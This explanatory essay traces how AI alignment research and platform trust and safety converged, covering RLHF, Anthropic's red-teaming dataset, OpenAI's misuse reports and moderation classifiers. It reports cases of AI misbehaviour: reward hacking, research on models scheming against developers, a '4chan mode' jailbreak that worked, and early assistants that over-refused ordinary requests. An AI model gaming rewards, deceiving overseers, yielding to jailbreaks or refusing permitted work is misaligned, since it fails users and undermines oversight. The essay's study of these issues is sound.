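*Types and degrees of alignment*, an essay on the possible targets of alignment, argues that developers must choose one, because a machine "cannot serve two masters any more than a man can". In practice a developer can rank several, perhaps putting its own prohibitions first, then the company's instructions, then the user's requests. A ranking settles the man's case, provided that the developer's rule against harassment is clear enough for the model to apply. But it also makes the developer the judge of what counts as harassment, a job that Facebook's rule-writers used to do. A trust and safety team would normally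 have started with the woman, but she has no place in the ranking, so her wishes count only if the developer, the company or the user cares about them.

### How a program learns what people prefer

The technique that developers later used to teach models to refuse such requests was first developed for problems like the cleaning robot's. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. Someone has to write the formula for the reward, and nobody really knows how to write one for a task such as scrambling an egg. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) replaced the formula with people's choices, in the training cycle that developers now use for chatbots. They tested it on Atari video games and simulated robots.

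The system cut clips of one or two seconds from the agent's attempts at a task. A contractor read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then watched two clips and picked the better one. The contractor could also declare a tie or say that the clips couldn't be compared, and the system left out pairs that couldn't be compared. The reward model scored each moment of a clip and added up the scores, and training adjusted it until its totals predicted the contractors' choices. Meanwhile, the agent trained to earn high scores from the reward model, and clips of its new attempts went back to the contractors.

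The reward model's predictions depend on a short formula. If R(A) and R(B) are the total scores of two clips, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)),

where e is about 2.718. Equal scores give a chance of 50%. If A leads by one point the chance is about 73%, and if it leads by two it is about 88%. Chess ratings turn the gap between two players into a chance of winning in much the same way. During training, the reward model incurs a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the chance it gave to the person's actual choice. When A leads by two points, the penalty is about 0.13 if the person picked A and about 2.13 if the person picked B, so confident mistakes change the scores most. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that contractors answer at random one time in ten, which stops the predicted chance from ever rising above 95%.

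The method required little human time. Contractors judged an average pair in three to five seconds, and the experiments with real people took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. The simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback, although nobody had written a formula for one.

But a reward model only estimates what people like, and an agent may find behaviour that scores well but that people would dislike. This is another form of reward hacking, in which the agent exploits errors in the reward model. Christiano and colleagues found that it helped to keep collecting comparisons while the agent trained, so that people could see new behaviour of this kind and judge it worse.

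The calculation is the same whatever the contractors are comparing. A developer can replace the clips with two replies from a language model, and the task description with a set of content rules. The rater's job then closely resembles that of Facebook's moderators in Dublin, who had to apply someone else's written rules quickly and consistently. But a moderator's decision removes one post, whereas a rater's choice slightly changes how the model answers future requests, so a badly drafted rule affects those answers too. The model learns the preferences of whoever instructs the raters, so that person or company is, in practice, H.

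### Forums, grants and company laboratories

By 2015 alignment was attracting people well outside MIRI. Over 8,000 people signed an open letter that year calling for safe and beneficial AI, according to *Activism by the AI Community* (2020). The computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in August 2016. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) reports a significant increase in the number of publications from 2015 onwards.

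David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that most academics nevertheless regarded the field as "very fringe". In 2021 it still had no conference of its own, according to *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021), although workshops and panels on AI safety had become regular events at big machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML. Much of the discussion took place on LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum, where working on alignment professionally is not enough to become a member. When Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places, some told him that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

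Companies offered more money and computing power than universities could. DeepMind employed alignment researchers in the early 2010s, and OpenAI later did the same. Before ChatGPT, staff had a fair amount of freedom to do work with no commercial use. From about 2022 the companies became much stricter about what employees could publish, and a former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked drafts for anything unflattering. Researchers who wanted to work at neither a university nor a company could join non-profits such as Redwood Research, Apollo Research or METR, which tests advanced models.

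Most of the non-profits' money came from donors close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the causes where a donation does the most good. The largest, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has spent more than $205 million on work related to advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy had given MIRI over $14.7 million by July 2022, according to the effective altruism wiki's entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) argues that the forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions reinforced one another and produced a single community with shared values and methods.

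This probably kept everyday misuse off the agenda as much as any definition did. The donors had come to AI because they feared for humanity's future, and few people on the forums had ever handled an abuse report. A graduate student who wanted to study romance scams would have had no obvious place to apply.

It also affected what the field accepted as evidence. A fraud investigator at eBay could check a theory against next month's complaints, but alignment researchers had no complaints to check, so they tried to work out in advance how a system might go wrong. Soares and Fallenstein defended this approach by describing an earlier experiment in which a search algorithm had to build an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It would not have found that solution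 on a simulated board containing only the features that seemed relevant. They argued that even extensive testing would not be enough for a superintelligent machine, and that designers would need a formal understanding of why it should behave well in conditions that had not been tested.

Since then researchers have had capable models to test, and some of the tests look for behaviour that the earlier theorists predicted, such as "scheming", where a model secretly works against its developers. A group of critics quoted by Transformer compared this work with research 50 years ago on whether apes could learn language, in which hopeful scientists read too much into what the animals did. They pointed out that most papers on scheming come from a small set of overlapping authors, who belong to a tight-knit community and have argued that artificial general intelligence could arrive soon. The critics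 take the risk seriously and want better experiments. Their complaint is reasonable, though it would be harder to make about a field that studies harm regularly done to real people.

### Harm that nobody can undo

In 2021 Christiano described what he thought failure would look like to Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk. He compared a misaligned system to a bad employee and asked Filan to imagine ten such employees for every human. People would have handed over nearly all important work, including the running of most armies, to systems pursuing different goals from theirs. By the time anyone noticed, the systems might control the means of reassigning that work. Eventually, Christiano said, "you're not going to be able to roll back those changes". He guessed that alignment failures made the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation.

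The system itself would cause this kind of harm, which might happen only once and could not be reversed. eBay could tolerate a low rate of fraud because the next transaction would probably be fine and the company could often repay the victim. An acceptable rate makes little sense for something that can happen only once, which explains much of the field's impatience with fixes that work most of the time. The field also barely saw the man's messages as a problem, because harassment is common, society survives each case, and a person is to blame. A pandemic that someone started with a model's help would be much closer to the harm the field worried about, although a person would be to blame for that too.

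Critics thought this left too much out. Snoswell (2023), in *What is 'AI alignment'?*, complained that Silicon Valley's preoccupation with alignment distracted from concrete problems such as bias, misuse and the exploitation of workers. The criticism fits some researchers better than others. MIRI is now convinced that alignment will not be solved in time and campaigns for a halt to AI development. But Amodei and colleagues worried about small accidents as well as large ones, and Christiano told Filan that AI posed many risks unrelated to alignment.

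### How the two terms changed

Krueger, who works in the field, recalls in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* that the term "AI safety" caught on around 2015, partly because it made worries about extinction more respectable by grouping them with problems like self-driving car crashes. This grouping caused what *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2017) calls a "significant tension" between researchers concerned with near-term safety and those concerned with superintelligence. People who cared mainly about extinction increasingly said "alignment" instead, and Krueger's 2021 doctoral thesis called it the more popular and more specific term.

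Then language models gave "alignment" a commercial meaning. GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, could translate words into French, but it did not follow instructions, because OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word. To get a translation, a user had to type something like a list of English fruits with their French names, stop after "Apple", and let the model continue with "Pomme". Training on human feedback made such a model do what people asked. As Krueger explains in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, many AI researchers began to use "alignment" for getting language models to do what we want. This is not quite the same as getting them to want it, since a model that wants the right thing may still fail through ignorance. Christiano himself objected in 2022 to treating the alignment of current products as the whole subject. *Safety without alignment* (2023) complained that people in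 technology confused alignment with safety.

The meaning of "AI safety" also widened again. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) contrasts the focus on accidents in 2016 with a 2022 survey that also covered monitoring and the wider setting in which people use a system. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the simplest definition of the field, which is any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They find it appealing but argue that it conflicts with how researchers and organisations in the field talk. That definition would clearly include work against harassment by chatbot. Yet many people use "AI safety" as shorthand for preventing extinction, and some have switched to "AI security" because, in Krueger's account, the Trump administration and parts of the technology industry had tied "safety" to "wokeness".

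A researcher recently told Krueger, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. This confusion over terms matters for misuse because a company that calls its model well aligned may mean that it follows users' instructions or that it refuses to write threats, and the model cannot do both when a user asks for a threat.

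## How language model products brought the two together

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had covered deliberate misuse in one line. Less than two years later, a long report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), examined how people might use AI to attack others, considering only technology that existed or was plausible within five years. Its 26 authors included Amodei, Steinhardt and Jack Clark, who like Amodei then worked at OpenAI. The report defined malicious use loosely, as anything intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society, and distinguished it from AI safety, which it described as dealing with unintended harm.

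One of Brundage and colleagues' main worries was that AI would make attacks take less work. A criminal who emails strangers to get their passwords can send thousands of crude messages or only a few convincing ones, because convincing messages take longer to write. A program that wrote them would let him send thousands. Brundage and colleagues wanted AI researchers to learn from fields with more experience of such problems, above all computer security, and listed practices worth exploring. These included assessing the risks of a piece of research before publishing it, and keeping a system in one place and licensing access to it. OpenAI tried a version of each within two and a half years.

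The report grew out of a workshop at Oxford in February 2017 for experts on AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. The list did not include content moderation, although YouTube and Facebook had been dealing with malicious users for more than a decade. People in AI alignment and in trust and safety were both borrowing from computer security before they borrowed much from each other. In June 2023 the Atlantic Council's *Learning from Cybersecurity, Preparing for Generative AI* (2023) advised the trust and safety field to copy cybersecurity's training programmes, professional certificates and arrangements for sharing information about threats.

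### From withholding a model to renting it out

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a news story or a piece of fiction for several paragraphs, but declined to publish the full version. The company feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam. It released a much smaller version first, then larger ones in May and August, and finally the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some AI researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention, and two graduate students at Brown University had already published their own copy in August. But the delay set a precedent for holding back a language model because of what other people might do with it, and it gave outside researchers some months to study the smaller versions before the full release.

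Staged release controls only when a model becomes available. Once the full model was out, OpenAI could not see who was using it or stop them. OpenAI kept GPT-3, the much larger successor, on its own computers. From June 2020 customers sent in text and got the model's continuation back, and OpenAI said it would cut off anyone who used the service for purposes such as harassment or spam. This was close to the central licensing that Brundage and colleagues had suggested. It also meant that OpenAI had customers, accounts and terms of use, much as Tripod had in 1995.

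Latitude, a Utah start-up that made the text adventure game AI Dungeon, was an early OpenAI customer. Players typed what their characters did, and the model wrote what happened next. In the spring of 2021, a new monitoring system at OpenAI showed that some players were generating sexual stories about children. OpenAI told Latitude to act, and Latitude installed a filter. According to Wired, players complained that they could no longer mention an "8-year-old laptop" without setting off a warning. Latitude also said that its staff might read stories the filter flagged, including private ones, and some players cancelled their subscriptions.

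Tripod's abuse team would have recognised most of this, but the usual defence against child sexual abuse images, a database of known ones, could not catch newly written stories. When someone uploads an abusive picture to a social network, the company can treat that person as the source. In AI Dungeon the model had produced much of the text, so banning a player left open why the model had produced it and whether it would do the same for the next player. In practice, OpenAI's rule also took priority over whatever Latitude and its players wanted.

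### What OpenAI had not foreseen

In March 2022 OpenAI published an account of what it had learned about misuse. Brundage, who by then worked there, and Jan Leike, who ran the alignment team, were among its authors. OpenAI had mainly expected political disinformation. Earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand, so it had limited the length of text that customers could generate. A pilot study then suggested that the limits made little difference to how often people broke the rules, and OpenAI came to think that short posts drawing attention to misleading material might be a greater risk than long articles.

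OpenAI had meanwhile stopped hundreds of people and groups who were trying to misuse GPT-3, many of them for purposes it had not anticipated or had not expected to be so common. Examples in the account include role-play of racist fantasies and spam for dubious medical products, a use hardly anyone had planned for. These cases corrected expectations about misuse, as complaints do for a fraud team. Alignment researchers had never had that kind of correction. The cases may not have been a representative sample of misuse, since a competent propagandist is better at avoiding detection than someone selling fake pills.

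OpenAI also needed a better way of finding such text. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2022) describes the classifier the company built to detect sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment, among other things. The work began with a taxonomy (a list of categories with definitions) and instructions for labellers. Most of a service's traffic is harmless, so a random sample would have contained very little of the content the team wanted to detect. The team instead used active learning, which selects the examples likely to improve the classifier most and sends those to the labellers.

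"A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World" reports that classifiers built from a taxonomy with labelling instructions outperform off-the-shelf models. Some of that lead may come from scoring every classifier by OpenAI's definitions, which puts those built for slightly different rules at a disadvantage. OpenAI made its classifier free to developers who used its models, so a start-up like Latitude no longer had to build a filter from scratch. Dave Willner, whom OpenAI had hired as head of trust and safety in February 2022, had written much the same kind of taxonomy and instructions for Facebook's moderators.

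### Harmlessness as part of alignment

Amodei and Clark had left OpenAI by then and helped to found Anthropic, where researchers came to the problem of misuse through their work on alignment. They wanted to study alignment on a model that people could talk to, so they needed a definition they could test. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) called an AI aligned if it was "helpful, honest, and harmless". The paper described a harmless assistant as one that is not offensive or discriminatory, politely refuses to help with a dangerous act such as building a bomb, and ideally recognizes a disguised request for the same thing.

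This extended the definition of alignment to cover misuse, which Christiano's formula had left out. A harmless model refuses to write the man's threats. Harmlessness covers other people as well as the user, so the definition now takes into account the woman he wants to frighten, at least in principle.

Askell and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that this creates a conflict. They point out that one AI cannot be fully aligned with two people who want different things, and that a model that refuses to help build a bomb is less aligned with the person who asked. They leave open whether a model should answer to users, developers or humanity. They add that what counts as harmful varies between people and cultures, and that whoever deploys an AI will have to take responsibility for how alignment is defined. Social platforms had already had that responsibility for about fifteen years.

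Their first method was just a 4,600-word prompt made up of 14 invented conversations with a well-behaved assistant. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing anything dangerous, yet models that received the prompt often avoided harmful behaviour. Next, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to be helpful and harmless, using the method that had taught a simulated robot to do a backflip.

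Bai and colleagues collected two sets of human choices. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked the model for help with ordinary tasks and picked the better of two replies, which produced about 118,000 comparisons. For harmlessness, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model, for example by asking it to help plan a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply, which produced about 44,000. The researchers then trained reward models on these choices and trained the assistant to get high scores from those models.

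The two goals conflicted. A reward model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other, presumably because the most helpful answer to someone who wants to rob a bank is a good plan. Training on both sets of data together largely solved this, especially in larger models. Bai and colleagues found that models trained only to be helpful were easier to use for harm, and took this as a reason to curb harm directly as systems became more powerful.

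Some early versions became far too cautious, telling users to seek therapy or professional help at any sign of displeasure. Bai and colleagues explain that a model can get a very good harmlessness score by saying that it can't answer. To do that, it only has to learn "to classify harmful requests", which is easier than learning to be useful. Their data collection added to the problem. The crowdworkers always picked the worse reply, so the conversations got worse as they went on, and the model never saw a sophisticated answer to a harmful request. The researchers had hoped for something more like a hostage negotiator, who explains what is wrong with the request and perhaps talks the person out of it. They reduced the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests.

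### Nearly 39,000 attacks

Five months later Anthropic published a fuller account of the attacks themselves. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, released 38,961 of them for other researchers to use. The attackers were 324 crowdworkers in the United States, 307 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 from another site, Upwork. About 50 of them wrote some 80% of the attacks. Each attack went as follows:

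1. The worker wrote a short description of how they planned to attack the model.
2. The worker chatted with one of twelve models, without knowing which. There were four types, each in three sizes.
3. After each message the model offered two replies, and the worker chose the more harmful one.
4. At the end the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful).

Ganguli and colleagues told the workers to get the AI to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things" and gave them a few example topics. They considered harm complex and subjective, so they deliberately left the workers to decide what counted as harmful. Facebook's early moderators had similarly relied on their own judgment, under the rule "Feel bad? Take it down".

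The workers reported success about 35% of the time. The plain model was about as easy to attack as one with Askell and colleagues' prompt, although the prompt had looked effective in earlier, gentler tests. The hardest to attack was a model that wrote sixteen replies and showed only the two that the reward model rated least harmful, but it tended to stay harmless by being evasive. According to the reward model's scores, models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger. But those models had been trained to maximise these scores, which weakens the evidence, and the workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size.

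Ganguli and colleagues had reviewers label a sample of 1,000 attacks with up to two of 20 topics. They based the topics on academic lists of the harms of language models, other companies' content moderation guidelines, and a reading of the 100 most harmful conversations. The five most common were discrimination and injustice, hate speech and offensive language, violence and incitement, non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying and cheating, and bullying and harassment. Attacks involving non-violent unethical behaviour succeeded relatively often, perhaps because they were subtler. Across the whole collection, requests for advice on committing violence seemed to work better than attempts to make the model swear or insult people.

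The collection has large gaps. The models could write computer code, but nobody asked for a malicious program. Some workers earned money faster by filling in a template, asking for an insulting word for one group after another. Others asked how to make bombs or methamphetamine, and the researchers doubted that these workers could tell whether the answers were any good. Anthropic's own staff asked the model to enter "4chan mode", after a message board notorious for abuse, and it complied. That attack is missing from the data.

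The reviewers also disagreed about which attacks had worked. Agreement among the reviewers and the original attackers was 0.32, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. Similarly, Bai and colleagues had found that crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers chose the same reply about 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Ganguli and colleagues included what counts as a successful attack in their closing list of open questions. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) posed the same question four years later.

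For the study, Liane Lovitt interviewed several trust and safety professionals, whom the team knew directly or through a friend, about how to protect people who read disturbing text all day. On their advice, Anthropic paid the reviewers by the hour instead of setting quotas, let them preview a conversation and skip it, and set up a shared chat channel so that they would not feel alone. The 15 reviewers who answered a survey reported little distress, and some said the work was fun. But the interviews were about the workers' welfare. For what counts as harm, the team consulted the industry's published guidelines, which it used mainly to sort the attacks afterwards.

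### A content policy inside the model

By the end of 2022, developers were enforcing much of their content policies with a method for teaching models goals that nobody could write down. Markov and colleagues' main categories overlap heavily with the topics that Ganguli and colleagues used, although the two teams had different purposes. Markov's team wanted to label text that passed through a service, while Ganguli's team was describing what people tried to get out of a model trained to resist. A model that has learned to recognise harmful requests has something like a built-in moderation classifier, and it politely refuses the requests it identifies as harmful.

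Anthropic's crowdworkers followed their own sense of what was harmful rather than a rulebook copied from a platform, though they probably got some of that sense from years of using sites that removed hate speech and harassment. Anthropic did not rely on this kind of informal judgement for long. In December 2022, *Constitutional AI* described the company's method of training with an AI evaluator and written principles. Facebook had made much the same move from gut feeling to written rules.

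A refusal is still much weaker than a moderator's action, since it has no effect on the user's account. Someone with a good reason for asking also has no way to appeal. Bai and colleagues thought it wrong that private companies were opaquely deciding what models should refuse, under the control of people with a financial interest. They suggested that an independent organisation might collect the human judgements instead. Klonick and others had made similar complaints about social platforms.

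### People and politics

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Six weeks later, researchers from OpenAI, Georgetown University and the Stanford Internet Observatory published a joint report on how language models might change influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway opinion. The report grew out of an October 2021 workshop for experts on disinformation and machine learning. It proposed measures for each stage of such a campaign: building the model, getting access to it, spreading the text and getting people to believe it. For this kind of misuse, at least, AI companies and platforms needed information from each other. A company could see its model writing a hundred fake comments but not where they ended up, while the platform hosting them couldn't tell what had written them.

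Staff also moved, and the best-known moves were all from social platforms to AI companies, which were growing fast while the platforms were cutting back. Willner worked at OpenAI for about a year and a half, until July 2023. Ben Nimmo, who had tracked influence operations at Meta, joined OpenAI in 2024 and worked on its public threat reports.

The cuts began in earnest in late 2022, when Elon Musk bought Twitter and dismissed about half its staff within weeks. Layoffs at Meta, Google and Microsoft followed, making careers in trust and safety less secure, according to Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025). For *The end of trust and safety?* (2025), Moran and colleagues interviewed practitioners who described shrinking teams and narrower jobs. They blamed much of this on political pressure and executives who had lost interest.

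The pressure came mainly from American conservatives, who saw moderation as censorship. Jim Jordan, a Republican congressman, held hearings where he attacked social media companies for discussing the removal of posts with the Biden administration. Researchers also came under attack. The Stanford Internet Observatory, which had helped write the influence operations report, lost most of its leading staff in 2023 and 2024 amid lawsuits and congressional demands for documents, although Stanford said the observatory's work would continue. In January 2025, shortly before President Trump returned to office, Meta rewrote its hate speech rules to allow some attacks on women, immigrants and transgender people.

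Platformer's editor asked why nobody senior in trust and safety had resigned in protest. In Platformer's *Trust and safety workers on why they're not speaking out* (2025), readers replied that they feared for their safety and doubted anyone else would hire them. Several mentioned the harassment Roth had suffered after leaving Twitter. Others thought their work succeeded only because it stayed out of sight. One worker at a large platform defended the European Union's Digital Services Act, which Platformer had partly blamed for turning an idealistic profession into form-filling. The worker wrote that the old idealism had not worked and that "at least something gets done" with the power of the state behind the rules.

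AI companies probably found it easier to hire in these years, since experienced people were looking for work. But the teams they would exchange warnings with became weaker. An AI company that notices a customer writing fake comments for X gains little by reporting it if nobody at X has time to read the report.

AI was prominent at TrustCon by July 2025. Platformer reported panels on apps that make fake nude pictures of real people, on recognising AI-generated content, and on automating moderation with AI. In all three, AI was either a source of material for moderators to handle or a tool for handling it. None was about how a developer should train a model to behave, which is where an alignment researcher would have started.

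### Shared tools

The two fields have cooperated most closely on software. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that label content. It developed them with help from ROOST, a non-profit that provides free safety tools to online services. A developer gives the model a written policy and a text, and the model reasons about whether the text breaks the policy. Markov and colleagues' classifier had OpenAI's categories built in, and changing one would have meant labelling new examples and training again. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a dating app and a children's game can use the same model with different rules, and either can change its rules quickly, without retraining.

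*CoPE* (2025), from Zentropi, a company Willner co-founded, presents a much smaller model for the same kind of work. The concrete rules he had wanted for Facebook's moderators should suit a machine too. His career illustrates how the two fields met, although few others have worked in all three roles.

The two fields have come together most in child safety. OpenAI's *Introducing the Child Safety Blueprint* (April 2026) made proposals for American law and practice, and included comments from two state attorneys general, the charity Thorn and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which runs the American reporting hub for child sexual abuse material. On November 16, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced several tools that followed from the blueprint. The most important is an image classifier that vetted organisations can use for free.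 It is meant to catch images that nobody has examined before, whereas PhotoDNA recognises only copies of images that someone has. The classifier also indicates whether AI may have made an image.

According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool and still find about as many abusive ones. A flagged image would therefore be about twice as likely to be abusive, and reviewers would waste much less time. These figures don't show how many abusive images both tools miss. Early users had mixed results, partly because they measured different things. Reviewers at fal, which runs image-generating models, confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material. At invideo AI, which makes video software, one in four flagged cases led to a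 ban.

OpenAI also now warns ChatGPT users who look for such material about the consequences and tells them where to get help. It deletes the conversation and suspends their access for 24 hours, and repeated attempts can lead to longer suspensions, a closed account or a report to the authorities. The company has also joined Lantern, a programme through which technology companies tell each other about accounts and activity linked to child abuse. A trust and safety manager in 2015 would have been familiar with nearly all of these measures, though not with their use in a chatbot.

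AI companies find it easy to cooperate against child abuse material, as platforms did, because there is almost nothing to disagree about. AI companies and platforms have no comparable cooperation on harassment or political deception, and companies still disagree about where to set the limits.

### How far they have joined

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to measure a divide of this kind, though it studied a neighbouring one, between AI safety and AI ethics. Ethics here means research on fairness, accountability and the harm that automated systems do now, especially to disadvantaged groups. To see who writes papers with whom, Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025.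 Among authors with at least two of the selected papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one side.

The study measures AI ethics research, not trust and safety. It counts an academic who tests a hiring program for racial bias, but almost certainly not someone who investigates fraud rings at a marketplace. Its twelve conferences do not include TrustCon, and it does not cover journals such as the *Journal of Online Trust and Safety*. The result makes a similar gap between alignment and trust and safety plausible, but this is a guess, based on the reasoning that safety researchers who rarely write with other academics seem unlikely to write often with fraud investigators.

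Even for ethics, the gap may be smaller than the headline figure suggests. About half of the authors with two or more papers had work that matched keywords from both sides. Roytburg and Miller also stress that connections between the fields depend on very few people, with the best-connected 1% of authors lying on 58% of the shortest routes from one side to the other. But the figure was still about 53% when they shuffled the labels at random, so most of that concentration comes from the shape of the network rather than the divide. The share of author pairs within five steps of each other is better evidence. It was 16.9% for pairs with one author on each side, against 21.5% with shuffled labels, so the gap is real but modest.

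Co-authorship would be a poor measure of trust and safety because most of its practitioners publish little and some are afraid to speak at all. For example, Markov and colleagues' paper, which appeared at one of the twelve conferences, describes a tool that an AI company built to enforce content rules on its own models. Roytburg and Miller's scheme could classify the paper as safety, ethics, or both, or exclude it. Job histories and records of which companies pass warnings to each other and act on them would be more informative, but much of that information belongs to the companies.

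## The trust and safety case: misuse is abuse by people

Trust and safety teams dealt with fraud, harassment, child exploitation and propaganda long before people could use chatbots for them. Many people in the field therefore argue that most present misuse of language models is familiar abuse with a new tool. They say that people who have dealt with such abuse for two decades know how it adapts, so their methods should lead the response. This argument is compatible with many differences between a chatbot and a social network, as long as those differences matter less than the experience.

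Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, teaches a version of this view at Stanford with Jeff Hancock, a professor of communication. According to its web page, Stanford's *CS 152 Trust and Safety* (2026), the course deals with the ways people abuse online services and AI to cause "real human harm". In the opening lecture, *An Introduction to Trust and Safety* (2026), Stamos told some 125 students that this year's projects would include more problems specific to AI. He also showed them a job advert from OpenAI for someone to investigate abuse and fraud, and a similar one from the chat service Discord. Stanford's *Reading Syllabus* lists two lectures on AI safety, one just before hate speech and harassment and the other just before fraud.

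In the first of those AI safety lectures, Stamos described four communities that use the term "AI safety" differently:

| Community | Main concern | When it expects harm | What it asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment | Threats to human survival from artificial general intelligence | In 4 to 25 years | Will AI kill us? |
| Fairness research | Biased systems and who answers for them | Now | Does AI discriminate? |
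| Trust and safety | Abuse on platforms and how to moderate it | Now | How do people misuse AI? |
| AI security | Attacks on AI systems | Now, as part of daily operations | How could someone hack AI? |

A second table in the same lecture sorts the problems by who causes the harm. Under the heading "Misuse / Trust & Safety", the cause is "a human using AI as a tool", and the examples are deepfake fraud and AI-made child sexual abuse material. Stamos says the trust and safety community has "decades of operational experience" with problems that AI safety researchers are only now discovering.

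That column covers more than its examples suggest. When Stamos fits the AI companies' own safety frameworks into his scheme, he also puts their work on biological weapons and hacking under misuse, though few content moderators have ever dealt with pathogens. The heading also links misuse to trust and safety without justification. People cause misuse, but another field may be better at preventing it, just as the engineers who design car locks may prevent more thefts than the police do.

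### How familiar the abuse is

Romance scams are some of the best evidence for the view that misuse is abuse by people. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network, very likely in Cambodia, that invented a dating agency called Klub Romantis and advertised it on social media to Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist sent the men to Telegram, where workers used ChatGPT and automated software to persuade them to pay for a series of "tasks". The scammers called the last and largest payment the "kill". One worker identified as a "scammer" when asking ChatGPT for tax advice.

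OpenAI divides such frauds into the ping (a first contact), the zing (a strong emotion) and the sting (the money), and notes that swindlers once worked by letter and telegram. Its investigators also found that AI-written text mattered less than one might expect. Some AI-generated social media posts drew tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch drew almost none, probably because some of the accounts posting them were much more popular. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two Chinese propaganda campaigns, one of which blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. Most of their posts got little or no response. If success depends on accounts, adverts and audiences, people who have policed those things for years have a good claim to lead the work against misuse.

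However, these reports can't show that *most* misuse is familiar, because they describe only cases that OpenAI caught and chose to publish, and give no figure for misuse as a whole. Investigators who trained at social platforms may also be best at finding the kinds of abuse they found there.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, gives a more mixed picture. Its seven areas of harm include scams and influence operations, as well as biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). According to CyberScoop, Anthropic found that AI had removed the skill advantage state-sponsored hackers once had over lone criminals. One group of Chinese undergraduates was running what the outlet calls an "exploit foundry", producing ways to break into software.

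The most important change is how many people can now do this. One could still call it old abuse with a new tool, but that would leave the change out. Hacking is also familiar mainly to computer security specialists, whom Stamos counts as a separate community. So even when a kind of misuse has a long history, trust and safety teams may not know it best.

### What two decades taught

The fullest account of what the field has learned comes from Antonina Vykhrest, who has worked on safety at TikTok and directed trust and safety at the games company Rockstar. Vykhrest (2025), in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, compares the present with 2018, when public opinion turned against the big platforms after a run of scandals. She thinks AI companies could avoid repeating that experience if they took five lessons from it:

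- Safety depends on people as well as technology. Child development experts, for instance, should belong to the teams that design AI for minors, and do more than test the result.
- Teams should ask what could go wrong, and for whom, before they build a feature. Later repairs cost far more and work less well.
- Companies should publish their safety test results, including the failures. Meta's policy of letting chatbots hold romantic conversations with children came out through a leak, which did more damage to trust than disclosure would have.
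- Unintended harm is inevitable, so companies need ways to notice new kinds of it, respond, and warn the rest of the industry.
- The people a system is likely to hurt should help to design it, and companies should pay them for their expertise.

This advice is sensible, but much of it would apply equally to other industries, such as aircraft manufacturing. Most of it also describes things that platforms failed to do. Vykhrest recalls that early moderation teams often ignored cultural context, so they removed too much in some places and too little in others, and that companies took years to share information about terrorist content. People can learn a great deal from such failures, but a field that has often failed has a weaker claim to lead.

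In the podcast by Frazier and colleagues, Ravi Iyer, the former Meta data scientist, said that most trust and safety workers would not propose hiring more such workers as the solution, because "it's not a winning battle". A defender of trust and safety could answer that these workers usually knew what to do but lacked the power to do it, as many practitioners told Shulruff and Menking in interviews. In that case, an AI company would have to give its trust and safety team more authority than the platforms did, or it would probably get the same results.

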